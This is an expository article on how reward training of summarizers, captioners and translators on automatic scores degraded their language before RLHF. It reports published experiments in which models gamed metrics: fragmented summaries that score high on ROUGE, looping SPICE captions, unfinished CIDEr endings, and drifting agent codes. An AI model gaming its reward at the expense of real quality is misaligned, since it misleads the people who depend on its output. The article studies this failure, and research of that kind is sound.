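# How reinforcement learning degraded machine-written language before RLHF

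## Training text generators by imitation and by reward

A text generator first learns by imitating human text. Researchers can then train it with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, but the score can rise while the writing gets worse. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a system to condense news articles and rewarded it for sharing wording with a human-written summary. Its summary of a motor-racing report opened with two sentences copied almost word for word from the article and ended with "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." This summary scored 50.00. A version trained only to imitate human summaries scored 41.58 for a summary with one fragment and one invented fact.

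Failures of this kind appeared between about 2015 and 2020 in summarizers, image captioners, translation systems and dialogue agents. The reward in these systems was either an automatic score, computed by comparing generated text with human references, or the result of a task, such as whether a partner picked the right image. Neither modeled what people prefer, whereas in the later method of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's judgments of outputs. Researchers came to call it language drift when a model's text moves away from human language while the model trains for a reward.

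### Learning by next-word prediction

Almost all of this work started from a supervised model, a network trained only to imitate human text. Given an input x (an article, an image, a French sentence) and the words so far, the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text y is the product of the probabilities of its successive words:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

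For a human-written text from the training data, this product is the likelihood, and training adjusts the network's parameters to raise it. In practice, training lowers the sum of −log p over the words, known as the cross-entropy loss.

Perplexity expresses the likelihood of a text per word. Suppose a model gives the four words of a caption the probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25. The likelihood is 0.0025 and the perplexity is 0.0025 to the power −1/4, about 4.5, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four or five equally likely words. A good model on a news or caption dataset of the time might reach a perplexity of 50, while an untrained network has a perplexity close to the size of its vocabulary, about 10,000.

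Training a model to imitate human text discourages ungrammatical language as a by-product. The probabilities at each position sum to one, so any probability the model puts on an ungrammatical continuation leaves less for the words people actually wrote, which raises its loss. Every training example therefore pushes the model toward human usage, which training on a reward alone does not do.

### Two reasons for adding a reward

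Attempts to train these generators on the scores themselves go back to *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), by Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues at Facebook AI Research. They identified two defects in training by imitation.

One problem is exposure bias. The model is trained to predict each word from the human words before it, but in use it must predict from its own earlier words. A poor choice creates a context unlike anything in the training data, so the next choice is more likely to be poor too, and the errors accumulate. An earlier remedy fed the model some of its own words during training but kept the human text as the target. Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that the target may then not fit what the model has written. If the human text is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target word is "walk" again.

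The other defect is that the training objective differs from the automatic scores developers used to compare systems. BLEU, the usual score for translations, measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in a reference translation, and it penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE, the usual family of scores for summaries, measures how much the output's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary. Neither formula is differentiable, so ordinary gradient-based training cannot optimize it directly. Paulus and colleagues added that an article has many valid summaries. Likelihood training rewards only the one in the dataset, whereas ROUGE allows for some reordering and rephrasing.

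In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) similarly noted that a caption's likelihood correlates poorly with human assessments of its quality. They also noted that the standard scoring formulas were not much better. These formulas gave people's captions lower scores than those of the systems that had won a 2015 captioning contest, although people still wrote far better captions. Training on such a formula instead of likelihood could therefore introduce a different mismatch with human judgment.

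Reinforcement learning seemed to fix both defects, because the model trains on text it has generated and the reward can be any number. But with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, there are so many possible sentences that a network starting from random choices almost never produces one worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain reinforcement learning to converge. Their method, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), starts from the supervised model instead. At first it applies the reward only to the last two or three words of each text and the imitation loss to the rest. It then moves the boundary toward the beginning in stages, until the reward applies to the whole text and human writing is used only to compute the score.

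MIXER raised ROUGE-2, the version of ROUGE that counts two-word sequences, from 13.01 to 16.22 on news headlines. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, rose from 17.74 to 20.73 on German-to-English translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 on image captions. These gains are harder to interpret because the headline generator trained on ROUGE scored only 5.80 on BLEU, below the purely supervised model's 8.16. A headline generator trained on BLEU scored 9.32.

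### The policy-gradient update

Reward training seeks the parameters θ that maximize the expected reward, which is the average of the reward r(y) over all the texts the model might produce, weighted by their probabilities:

J(θ) = Σ p(y | x) × r(y)

Nobody can sum over every possible text, so the usual algorithm, REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates the slope of J from samples. The model generates a text y, the formula or task returns r(y), and the parameters change by

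Δθ = α × (r(y) − b) × ∇ log p(y | x)

The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make this text more likely. The middle factor compares the text's reward with a baseline b, an estimate of the model's usual reward. The update makes the text more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below, and a larger difference produces a larger change. The learning rate α scales the whole step.

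The baseline reduces the noise from relying on one sample at a time. It leaves the average update unchanged, provided it does not depend on the text just sampled. Probabilities sum to one, so the gradients ∇ log p(y | x) average to zero over the model's own samples, and so does any constant multiple of them. Ranzato and colleagues predicted the baseline from the network's internal state. Paulus and colleagues used the reward of the text the model produces when it always picks the most likely word.

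The logarithm of a text's probability is a sum over its words, and the basic method multiplies each word's term by the same factor, r(y) − b. If a summary beats the baseline because its opening is accurate, training therefore also reinforces any bad text that follows. Liu and colleagues criticized MIXER on this point and estimated a separate value for each word by letting the model complete the text several times from that word onward and averaging the rewards. This assigns credit more precisely but leaves the reward itself unchanged.

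### Why the objective does not protect language

The expected reward contains no term for grammar, meaning or resemblance to human text. Training starts from the supervised model's parameters but does not use that model again. An example with only two possible outputs shows the consequence.

Suppose the supervised model writes a grammatical sentence with probability 0.98 and a fragment with probability 0.02. If the reward is 0.40 for the sentence and 0.50 for the fragment, the expected reward is 0.98 × 0.40 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.402. Each output has a logit, the raw number that the network converts into a probability. The slope of the expected reward with respect to an output's logit is the output's probability times its reward minus the expected reward, or 0.02 × (0.50 − 0.402) = 0.00196 for the fragment and 0.98 × (0.40 − 0.402) = −0.00196 for the sentence.

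Individual samples look very different from this average, as the pushes on the fragment's logit show:

| Text sampled | Probability | Push without a baseline | Push with a baseline of 0.402 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.98 | −0.008 | +0.00004 |
| Fragment | 0.02 | +0.49 | +0.096 |
| Average | | +0.00196 | +0.00196 |

Without a baseline, 49 of every 50 updates slightly lower the fragment's probability and one raises it a lot. A baseline reduces this variation without changing the average update.

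The slope is small because the fragment is rare, but it is always positive. If p is the fragment's current probability, the slope equals 0.1 × p × (1 − p). It grows until the two outputs are equally likely, then shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1. With a learning rate of 1, the average update raises p from 0.02 to 0.5 in about 280 steps and to 0.98 in about 280 more. The supervised model's strong preference for the sentence only delays this outcome.

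With a real vocabulary the delay can be very long. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) simulated the choice of a single token (a word or piece of a word) from about 30,000. The reward was 2 for the best token, 1 for the ten tokens that were most likely at the start, and 0 for the rest. Within 100,000 steps, the best token became the most likely only if it had started in second place. When it started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed even after a million steps. Reward training of this kind mostly promotes what the supervised model already produces fairly often. In the networks of the period, that could include sentence fragments. The supervised summary of the racing report, for example, already contained the two-word sentence "The Briton."

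If the sentence and the fragment earn the same reward, each output's reward equals the average, so both slopes are zero and the objective has the same value whichever text the model writes. The probabilities can still change, because each update is estimated from a sample. Choshen and colleagues tested this by giving every token a reward of 1 and applying a single update to each of 10,000 distributions taken from a translation model. Although the average update in this setting is zero, most updates raised the probability of the tokens that were already most likely, and the mean entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread, fell from 2.9 to 2.85. A baseline exactly equal to the shared reward would remove this noise, but real baselines are estimates. The outputs also share parameters with thousands of other contexts, so updates for those contexts change their probabilities too.

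Researchers disagreed about how much of the benefit of reward training came from such effects. In a full translation system, Choshen and colleagues raised BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73 with a meaningful reward and to 30.72 with a constant one. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that a system has little left to learn when it is rewarded on the kind of text it was already trained on. When they moved a system to a new kind of text, policy-gradient training with informative rewards gained up to 4.5 BLEU. A constant reward gained 0.09 on average, and only after they had cut the learning rate. Their result suggests that the reward is the main influence on training when rewards differ, and that noise determines the outcome when they are equal.

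When the reward comes from a task, different messages often earn the same reward. Including "the" in a message, for example, may not change what the partner does with it. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) had one network translate French into English and a second translate that English into German. They rewarded the first network according to the probability the second assigned to the correct German. Ending the sentence did not increase the first network's reward, and it tended to repeat the same token until the researchers capped the length. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) wrote more generally that agents trained only for task completion "have no incentive to preserve the initial language structure".

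They also showed that the English could deteriorate without the noise of REINFORCE, by replacing policy gradients in the same translation game with a technique that passes an approximate gradient from the second network back to the first.

### Forgetting the language or finding a better code

An objective that leaves language unprotected does not settle why the language actually deteriorates. Researchers have offered two explanations.

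The first explanation is that training for reward overwrites what the model learned by imitation. The same parameters hold its grammar, its word meanings and its skill at the new task, and training no longer includes examples that would preserve the grammar and word meanings. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) rewarded a captioner when a partner network used its caption to pick the right one of two pictures. The captions degenerated into strings such as "it is camping camping". They explicitly attributed this to catastrophic forgetting, a network's loss of old skills while it learns new ones.

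The second explanation is that the model finds a code that gets more reward than human language does. A partner that trains alongside the speaker can adapt to any convention that reliably separates one case from another, and it does not need articles or verb endings. In a clear example from Lee and colleagues, a French-to-English network wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 cases where the reference had "child", although no training data linked the two words. In the examples they printed, the German network correctly produced "Kind" ("child"). The substitution looks like a new convention because it recurred and the partner could decode it, whereas forgetting alone would probably make word choice erratic.

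The explanations imply different effects from an anchor, which is any part of training that pulls the model back toward human text. If the model is forgetting human language, an anchor should restore it without lowering the reward. If the drifted language is a better code, an anchor should lower the reward.

On this test, the translation game results support forgetting as the explanation. Without an anchor, the two networks scored 24.51 BLEU in German. When Lee and colleagues added a reward for fluent English, the score rose to between 26.88 and 27.67, so the drifted English was not only worse English but also less effective at passing information between the networks.

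Results from the picture game are more mixed. On difficult pairs of pictures, the partner chose correctly 82% of the time when the captioner trained on reward alone. Adding a lightly weighted captioning loss raised this to 94%, but making the weight ten times heavier lowered it to 90%. A speaker that Lazaridou and colleagues trained from scratch, with no exposure to English, reached 98%, though human listeners did no better than chance with its messages. A code that earned more reward than English therefore apparently existed, but the drifting captioner had not found it. The 98% should be discounted somewhat, because the speaker trained from scratch saw both pictures and chose among 100 symbols, while the captioner saw only the target and had 2,685 words to explore.

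A much later study of a larger model complicates the claim that reinforcement learning causes forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. Performance on unrelated benchmarks barely changed, whereas supervised training that reached similar accuracy on the new tasks reduced it substantially.

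They attribute the difference to the source of the training texts. Reward training reweights outputs that the model already produces, so among equally good solutions it tends to settle on one close to the original model. Supervised training can pull the model toward answers far from its own. With both methods, the model forgot more when its output probabilities on the new task moved further from their original values. That distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

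Reward updates do not erase earlier skills merely because those skills are not rehearsed. But the tendency to stay close helps only when some nearby solution earns as much as the distant ones. In the two-output case with unequal rewards, the fragment is the only optimum, so a preference for nearby solutions cannot preserve the sentence. Unlike the early experiments, those of 2025 used a far larger model and had no partner adapting to its wording, and their benchmarks tested knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following more than the fluency of messages. Their results make it more likely that the degradation came from what the early rewards favored, but they do not show that the small networks of 2019 forgot nothing.

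### Repetition that comes from decoding

Models trained only by imitation can also produce repetitive text, so repetition alone is not evidence of damage from reward training. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) obtained endless loops from GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model that had only imitated web text. The loops arose in decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. With beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and looks for the most probable one, the model continued a story about unicorns by endlessly repeating the name of a Mexican university. Each repetition of a phrase made another repetition more probable.

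*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) compared human text with the output of a supervised model that always picks the most likely next word. On average, 43% of the word sequences in the model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in the human ones. The training data also contribute to repetition. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) reported a strong correlation, across five datasets, between repetition in the training text and repetition in the output, and reduced repetition in the output with a training method that drops out repetitions.

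Experimenters can separate the effects of training and decoding by changing one at a time. Holtzman and colleagues kept the model and changed the decoding. They drew each word at random from the smallest set of words whose combined probability passed a threshold, and the loops largely disappeared. Paulus and colleagues used the same beam search for every summarizer they compared, so the fragments at the end of the racing summary come from the difference in training.

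The two sources can also compound each other. In Choshen and colleagues' translation system, reward training lowered the average entropy of the next-token probabilities from 3.45 to 2.82. As probability concentrates on fewer words, random sampling becomes more like always taking the likeliest word, the decoding method most prone to loops.

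## Summaries trained to score well on ROUGE

The racing summary comes from an experiment in which Paulus and colleagues compared three versions of one summarizer. They used CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of the two outlets' news articles, each with a short human-written summary. The training set held 287,113 articles. Articles averaged 632 tokens and summaries 53. The network wrote one word at a time, either choosing it from a vocabulary of 50,000 or copying it from the article.

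The supervised model learned only to imitate the reference summaries. The reward-only model started from the supervised model's parameters and was then trained only to raise its ROUGE score. The mixed model started from the same parameters but was trained on both the reward and the reference summaries. At test time, the decoder prevented all three models from producing the same three-word sequence twice.

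### Self-critical training

For the reward, Paulus and colleagues used self-critical training, a form of REINFORCE that Steven Rennie and colleagues had devised for image captioning in 2016. The model writes a sampled summary yˢ of each article, drawing each word at random according to its probabilities, and a greedy summary ŷ, taking the most likely word at every step. Training lowers this loss:

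L_rl = (r(ŷ) − r(yˢ)) × Σ log p(yˢₜ | yˢ₁, …, yˢₜ₋₁, x)

This is the policy-gradient update with the greedy summary's score as the baseline. Writing it as a loss reverses the order of the subtraction. The greedy summary is close to what the model would write in ordinary use, so training reinforces only samples that improve on the model's current behavior. The baseline rises as the model improves, and the method needs no second network to predict the reward.

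### What ROUGE-L rewards

The reward was ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the generated text and the reference, with or without other words in between. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency* (Cao, 2021) gives the calculation. Precision is the length of that series, L, divided by the number of words in the generated text, m. Recall is L divided by the number of words in the reference, n. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2L/(m + n).

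The reference summary of the racing report begins "Button denied 100th race start for McLaren", which is seven words. Three possible outputs compare with those seven words as follows:

| Generated text | Words | Common subsequence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button missed the race | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Button was denied his 100th race for McLaren | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
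| Button denied race. For McLaren. | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The first text scores worst, although it is a correct paraphrase. The second, the opening sentence of the supervised model's summary, scores lower than the fragments because the words "was" and "his" make it grammatical but reduce its precision, since neither occurs in the headline-style reference.

The fragments' two full stops do not lower the score if the scorer skips punctuation. Paulus and colleagues do not state whether theirs did, but their example allows a check. They printed ROUGE-1 scores, which count shared single words in any order, for all three models' racing summaries. Their dataset replaced named entities with placeholder tokens, so "Lewis Hamilton" and "Bahrain Grand Prix" can each be treated as one word. If hyphenated words count as two and punctuation does not count, the scores come to 41.58 for the supervised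 model, 50.00 for the reward-only model and 44.00 for the mixed model, exactly as published. Counting full stops would give about 45.5, 48.8 and 48.1. The scorer used for evaluation therefore almost certainly skipped punctuation, and the one used for the reward probably did too.

By the same count, the reward-only summary would still have scored exactly 50.00 without its broken ending. The ending, from "In 11 races" onward, has twelve words if "2,000" counts as two, and three of them ("in", "races" and "and") add matches with the reference. On ROUGE-L, with each summary treated as one continuous sequence, the ending lowers the score only from about 37.5 to 37.0.

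This follows from the formula, because adding words raises the score, 2L/(m + n), whenever the fraction of them that match is more than half the current score. At a score of 0.50, one match in every four added words keeps the score the same, and common words such as "in" and "the" often match.

The formula may also explain what happened when Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The summaries almost always ran to the maximum length, and many stopped in mid-sentence. ROUGE-2 scores are low because they require pairs of adjacent words to match, and the supervised model averaged about 0.15. If the reward was an F1 score, adding text raised it whenever more than about 7% of the added word pairs matched. For ROUGE-L, where the supervised model averaged about 0.35, the corresponding threshold is about 18%.

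A false statement can also score well on word overlap. In the reference, Lewis Hamilton qualified and finished ahead of Nico Rosberg. The reward-only summary replaces Hamilton with Jenson Button, who never started the race, yet nearly all the words in that passage count as matches.

### Higher scores and lower ratings

To find out whether the scores reflected better summaries, Paulus and colleagues took 100 random test articles and had five people rate each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article). The raters saw the article, the reference and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which summary was which.

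| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only model had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the worst ratings. Its most common fault was short, truncated sentences toward the end of a summary, as in the racing example.

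The fall in relevance is more surprising than the fall in readability, since ROUGE is supposed to measure whether a summary has the right content. Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues reanalyzed these ratings in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) and found a correlation of 0.77 between readability and relevance. Readers apparently get little information from a summary they cannot follow. ROUGE-L correlated only weakly with either rating, at 0.13 for readability and 0.18 for relevance.

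Paulus and colleagues also trained on New York Times articles, where reward-only training raised ROUGE-1 from 44.26 to 47.22, but they did not have people rate those summaries. They tested one basic architecture and reported no margin of error for the ratings, so the mixed model's 0.28-point readability lead over the supervised model may be noise. The reward-only model's 2.58-point drop is much harder to attribute to noise. The ban on repeated three-word sequences may also have affected what the damage looked like, because it stopped the decoder from repeating whole phrases in a loop.

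Scialom and colleagues later found the same effect with a different architecture. Rewarding ROUGE-L raised their summarizer's ROUGE-1 from 42.24 to 45.62, but readability, as rated by three English speakers on summaries of 50 articles, fell from 7.07 to 2.14. The summaries often began sensibly and became meaningless as they went on. ROUGE-2 fell from 17.78 to 16.30 even as ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose, as one would expect if the model was choosing the right words but putting them next to the wrong ones.

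In both experiments, the summaries deteriorated toward their ends. A probable cause is that REINFORCE gives every word of a sample the same credit, while ROUGE penalizes a poor ending only slightly.

### Mixing imitation with the reward

Paulus and colleagues' remedy was to keep training on the reference summaries while training for the reward. The mixed loss is

L_mixed = γ L_rl + (1 − γ) L_ml

where L_ml is the ordinary imitation loss. They argued that this loss captures readability better than ROUGE does.

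Imitation can have more influence than its weight suggests, because the two parts of the training loss differ in size before weighting. The training loss weights the reward loss by γ = 0.9984 and the imitation loss by 1 − γ = 0.0016, a ratio of 624 to 1. In the imitation loss, the log-probability of each reference word has a coefficient of 1, which the weighting reduces to 0.0016. In the reward loss, the coefficient for each sampled word is the difference between the ROUGE scores of two summaries, which is usually small because the same model wrote both. If the scores differ by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward coefficient is about 0.02 after weighting, or about 12 times the imitation coefficient. If they differ by 0.0016, the two coefficients are about equal.

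Imitation also pushes the model toward human text on every article, whereas the reward term changes sign from sample to sample and partly cancels out. The value of γ is meaningful only relative to the units of the reward. Writing ROUGE on a scale from 0 to 100 would make the reward term 100 times larger without changing the task. Li, Lei and colleagues (2019) reused the value in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* and likewise attributed it to the different scales of the two losses.

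The mixed model also helps test the two explanations for language drift, that the model forgets how to write or that it discovers a higher-scoring code. Reward training alone raised ROUGE-L on CNN/Daily Mail by 3.59 points, while the mixed model gained only 1.41. An anchor that only restored forgotten grammar should not have reduced the reward so much, so the fragmented style apparently did score higher than readable prose. On the New York Times articles, however, the mixed model's ROUGE-L was only 0.17 points lower than the reward-only model's. Without ratings, it is impossible to tell whether the reward-only summaries of those articles were as broken as the ones on CNN/Daily Mail.

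Better grammar did not make the summaries accurate. The mixed model's racing summary consists of complete sentences, but one of them, "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", is false.

Jiang and Bansal (2018) adopted the mixture in *Closed-Book Training to Improve Summarization Encoder Memory* because Paulus and colleagues had shown that pure reward training gives high-scoring summaries that are not fluent. Their baseline summarizer's ROUGE-1 rose only from 36.70 to 37.02. METEOR, an overlap score that was not the reward, rose from 16.94 to 17.55. On a separate set of news articles that they had not trained on, ROUGE-1 rose from 37.15 to 39.92. The improvement therefore extended beyond the reward score and the training dataset, although none of these figures measures fluency.

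### Rewarding similar meaning

Another remedy is to replace ROUGE with a score that is harder to raise with fragments. Li and colleagues used BERTScore, which uses BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn each word into a vector. BERTScore pairs each word of one text with the most similar word of the other and averages the similarities, so a synonym can raise the score. The vectors also depend on the surrounding words, so a word in a broken sentence may match less well than the same word in a sound one.

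On CNN/Daily Mail, a pure ROUGE-L reward raised ROUGE-L from 29.46 to 33.89 but lowered BERTScore from 62.77 to 60.11. A pure BERTScore reward raised ROUGE-L to 30.96 and BERTScore to 66.93. Human judges compared the BERTScore model with one trained on ROUGE plus imitation, using 500 examples from each of two datasets. They found the BERTScore model's summary more fluent in 54.0% of the CNN/Daily Mail examples and less fluent in 31.7%. For headline-length summaries, the figures were 45.4% and 28.8%.

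Li and colleagues left out the decoding rule against repeated sequences so that repetition would be visible. In summaries from the model trained on ROUGE plus imitation, 66.82% of five-word sequences were repeats, compared with 22.03% for the BERTScore model. Some of the readability that Paulus and colleagues credited to the mixed loss may therefore have depended on their decoding rule.

BERTScore still penalized some faults only lightly. In one headline, the model wrote "vote yes to euro euro", and the extra word lowered the score only from 96.63 to 95.05. The judges' votes show that training on BERTScore did less damage than training on ROUGE. But the judges never compared the BERTScore model with the purely supervised one, so their votes don't show whether training on BERTScore made the writing better or worse than supervised training alone.

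### Rewarding answers to questions

Scialom and colleagues did include the supervised model in their human evaluation. Their reward measures whether a summary contains the information needed to answer questions about the article. A program turns a sentence from the article into a question by blanking out a named entity. A question-answering model then predicts the missing entity from the summary alone. The reward includes the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Because the questions come from the article, these two parts need no human-written summary.

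The question-answering scores should also favor readable text to some extent, because the question-answering model learned from ordinary prose and has to find the answer in the summary. On Paulus and colleagues' ratings, the probability part of the score correlated at 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance, and ROUGE's correlations were much lower. Scialom and colleagues combined both parts with ROUGE-L, first with equal weights and then with weights they had fitted to some of those ratings, which gave ROUGE-L a smaller share.

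| Training | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Combined reward, equal weights | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Combined reward, fitted weights | 6.96 | 6.21 |

The combined reward made summaries more relevant but not more readable. Readability stayed about the same as after imitation training when the reward used the fitted weights, and fell by more than a point when it used equal weights, which gave ROUGE-L a larger share.

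The settings Scialom and colleagues used do not support their conclusion that a better reward removes the need for imitation to keep the summaries readable. They trained the combined-reward models with γ = 0.5, which raises the weight on imitation from 0.0016 to 0.5, though the units of their reward may offset part of the increase. They also tried γ = 0.9984, which worked less well. They do not give γ for the ROUGE-L model, so weaker supervision may have contributed to its collapse to 2.14, along with the reward.

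### Overlap rewards for large language models

ROUGE is still a poor measure of fluency. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.31 between ROUGE-L and human fluency ratings on SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, compared with 0.76 for a language model prompted to judge fluency. Yet several recent studies have trained large language models on overlap scores without producing anything like the racing summary.

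*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest repetition of the early experiment. Li, Chang and colleagues used ROUGE-L to train Qwen2.5 models, a family of open-weight language models, to answer open-ended questions. Their algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It also includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the original model.

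In the 3-billion-parameter model, the share of repeated word pairs rose from 4.69% to 8.59%, and the average grade from a GPT-4 judge fell from 3.59 to 3.37 out of 5. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's grade fell further, from 3.21 to 2.62. Human raters, who were members of the research team, gave the larger model 3.31 after training, compared with 3.21 before. The reward may not have caused the repetition, since supervised training on the same reference answers, many of them casual Reddit posts, produced almost as much (8.29%). The human rating after supervised training was only 1.93.

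In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models to summarize news and scientific papers, using a reward that combined ROUGE with coverage of the source documents' topics. Like Paulus and colleagues with ROUGE-2, they had trouble with length. In early trials, summaries were up to five times the target length. They added a reward for staying near the target, along with a KL penalty.

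Results with BLEU are even more favorable to overlap rewards. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained language models to follow instructions with BLEU as the reward. A 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 40.0 for supervised training. One annotator judged its answers at least as good as those of a model trained on a learned reward for human preferences in 67.5% of cases, and a second annotator did so in 52.5%.

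Chang and colleagues credit stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. The starting model could matter a lot, because reward training mostly promotes text that a model already produces fairly often. ROUGE and BLEU are poor at rejecting fragments, but this matters less if the model almost never writes them. Among fluent answers, overlap with a good reference can be a useful guide to content. On 889 pairs of chatbot answers, BLEU with five references agreed with people's preferences 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always picking the longer answer.

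Reward training still changed the models' style in ways the references do not explain. After training on BLEU, a 3-billion-parameter model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references began that way. When trained on the learned reward instead, the same model began 70.6% of its answers with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues suspect that the training algorithm amplified slight tendencies the model already had.

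Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, had less success with BLEU. On open-ended tasks, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 11.6 before training, 31.6 after BLEU training and 36.3 after supervised training. The two studies used different references. Chang and colleagues also trained on the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores, whereas Jiang and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts chosen at random.

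Jiang and colleagues then applied the longest common subsequence, the basis of ROUGE-L, to keywords alone. A language model picks out the reference's key points and their keywords, which make up about 15% of the reference's words. The reward measures how many of these keywords the answer contains in the same order, and short programs check style, such as length and formatting. This reward raised the average to 39.8. Because it compares only keywords, the small words that made "Button was denied his 100th race for McLaren" grammatical would no longer lower a sentence's score.

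## Captions and translations trained on automatic scores

Summarizers trained on ROUGE wrote fragments, which barely lowered their scores. Image captioning shows more closely how the choice of score affects the errors, because researchers trained similar networks on the same photographs with different scores, and the captions went wrong in different ways. They used COCO, a collection of more than 120,000 photographs, each with at least five human-written captions.

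### SPICE and repeated phrases

SPICE almost entirely ignores grammar. A program parses a caption into a scene graph, which lists the objects the caption mentions, their attributes and the relations between them. "A red bus on a street" yields two objects (bus and street), one attribute (the bus is red) and one relation (the bus is on the street). SPICE then scores the caption by how well its list matches the one from the reference captions. Liu and colleagues describe it as the only score at the time that correlated strongly with human ratings. It also ranked people's captions above those of competing systems, which the older formulas had failed to do.

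When Liu and colleagues trained a captioner on SPICE alone, however, it wrote long captions full of repeated phrases. For a photograph of a fire engine, it described a red double-decker bus and went on "with a bus on the street with a bus on the street". The four captions they printed from this model are all 30 words long, the length at which they cut off test captions. Three stop mid-phrase, apparently because the model no longer ended its sentences.

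Li, Chen and Liu pointed out in *Meta Learning for Image Captioning* (2019) that SPICE does not penalize repeated entries in a scene graph. Once a caption has mentioned a bus on the street, a second mention leaves the score unchanged. Naming a new object is riskier because a wrong one lowers the score. A model that has run out of safe things to name can therefore repeat itself without lowering its score.

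This failure led Liu and colleagues to propose two criteria for a good score. Captions that people consider good should score high, and people should consider high-scoring captions good. SPICE meets the first criterion and fails the second. Its strong correlation with human ratings did not reveal the problem because it was measured on captions that people and existing systems had already written, few of which can have looped for 30 words. Reward training pushes a system toward any captions that score high, including kinds that nobody had rated.

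### CIDEr and unfinished endings

CIDEr compares a caption's short phrases with those in the references and gives less weight to phrases that are common across the dataset, so a match on "fire hydrant" raises the score much more than a match on "in a". It also penalizes captions that are too short. Captioners trained on CIDEr did not loop, but many of their captions broke off before the last noun.

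One such caption reads "a little girl holding a cat in a of a". It scored 1.48, while a person's caption for the same picture, "girl with a yellow shirt holding a small cat", scored 1.39. Li, Chen and Liu attribute these endings to the two features of CIDEr together. When a caption is short, a few extra words reduce the length penalty. Common phrases such as "with a" are the easiest to add because they occur in many references. Each match raises the score only slightly, but the model can get it without identifying anything else in the picture.

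Another of their examples suggests why the caption stops before the noun. One model described a bathroom "with a toilet and a sink and a", which scored 1.87 on CIDEr and SPICE combined. A second model wrote the same words and added "shower", which raised the score to 2.46. Finishing the phrase therefore helps when the noun is right. A wrong noun would match nothing, and it would usually be a rarer word, which is weighted more heavily. Stopping early seems to be a way to keep the credit for the safer words when the next one is uncertain.

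Li, Chen and Liu expected that adding SPICE to the reward would discourage such endings, since a relation with a missing object matches nothing in the references. The change raised the SPICE score slightly, from 21.0 to 21.3, but the unfinished bathroom caption apparently comes from a model trained on the combined reward.

*Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2018) measured how common the problem was. A caption counted as having a bad ending if it stopped on a phrase such as "with a", "on a" or "of a". After self-critical training on CIDEr, a model ended 72.7% of its captions this way on COCO's online test images. On a separate set of images, its rate was 43.7% and a simpler network's was 46.4%. The supervised models from which training started produced no bad endings.

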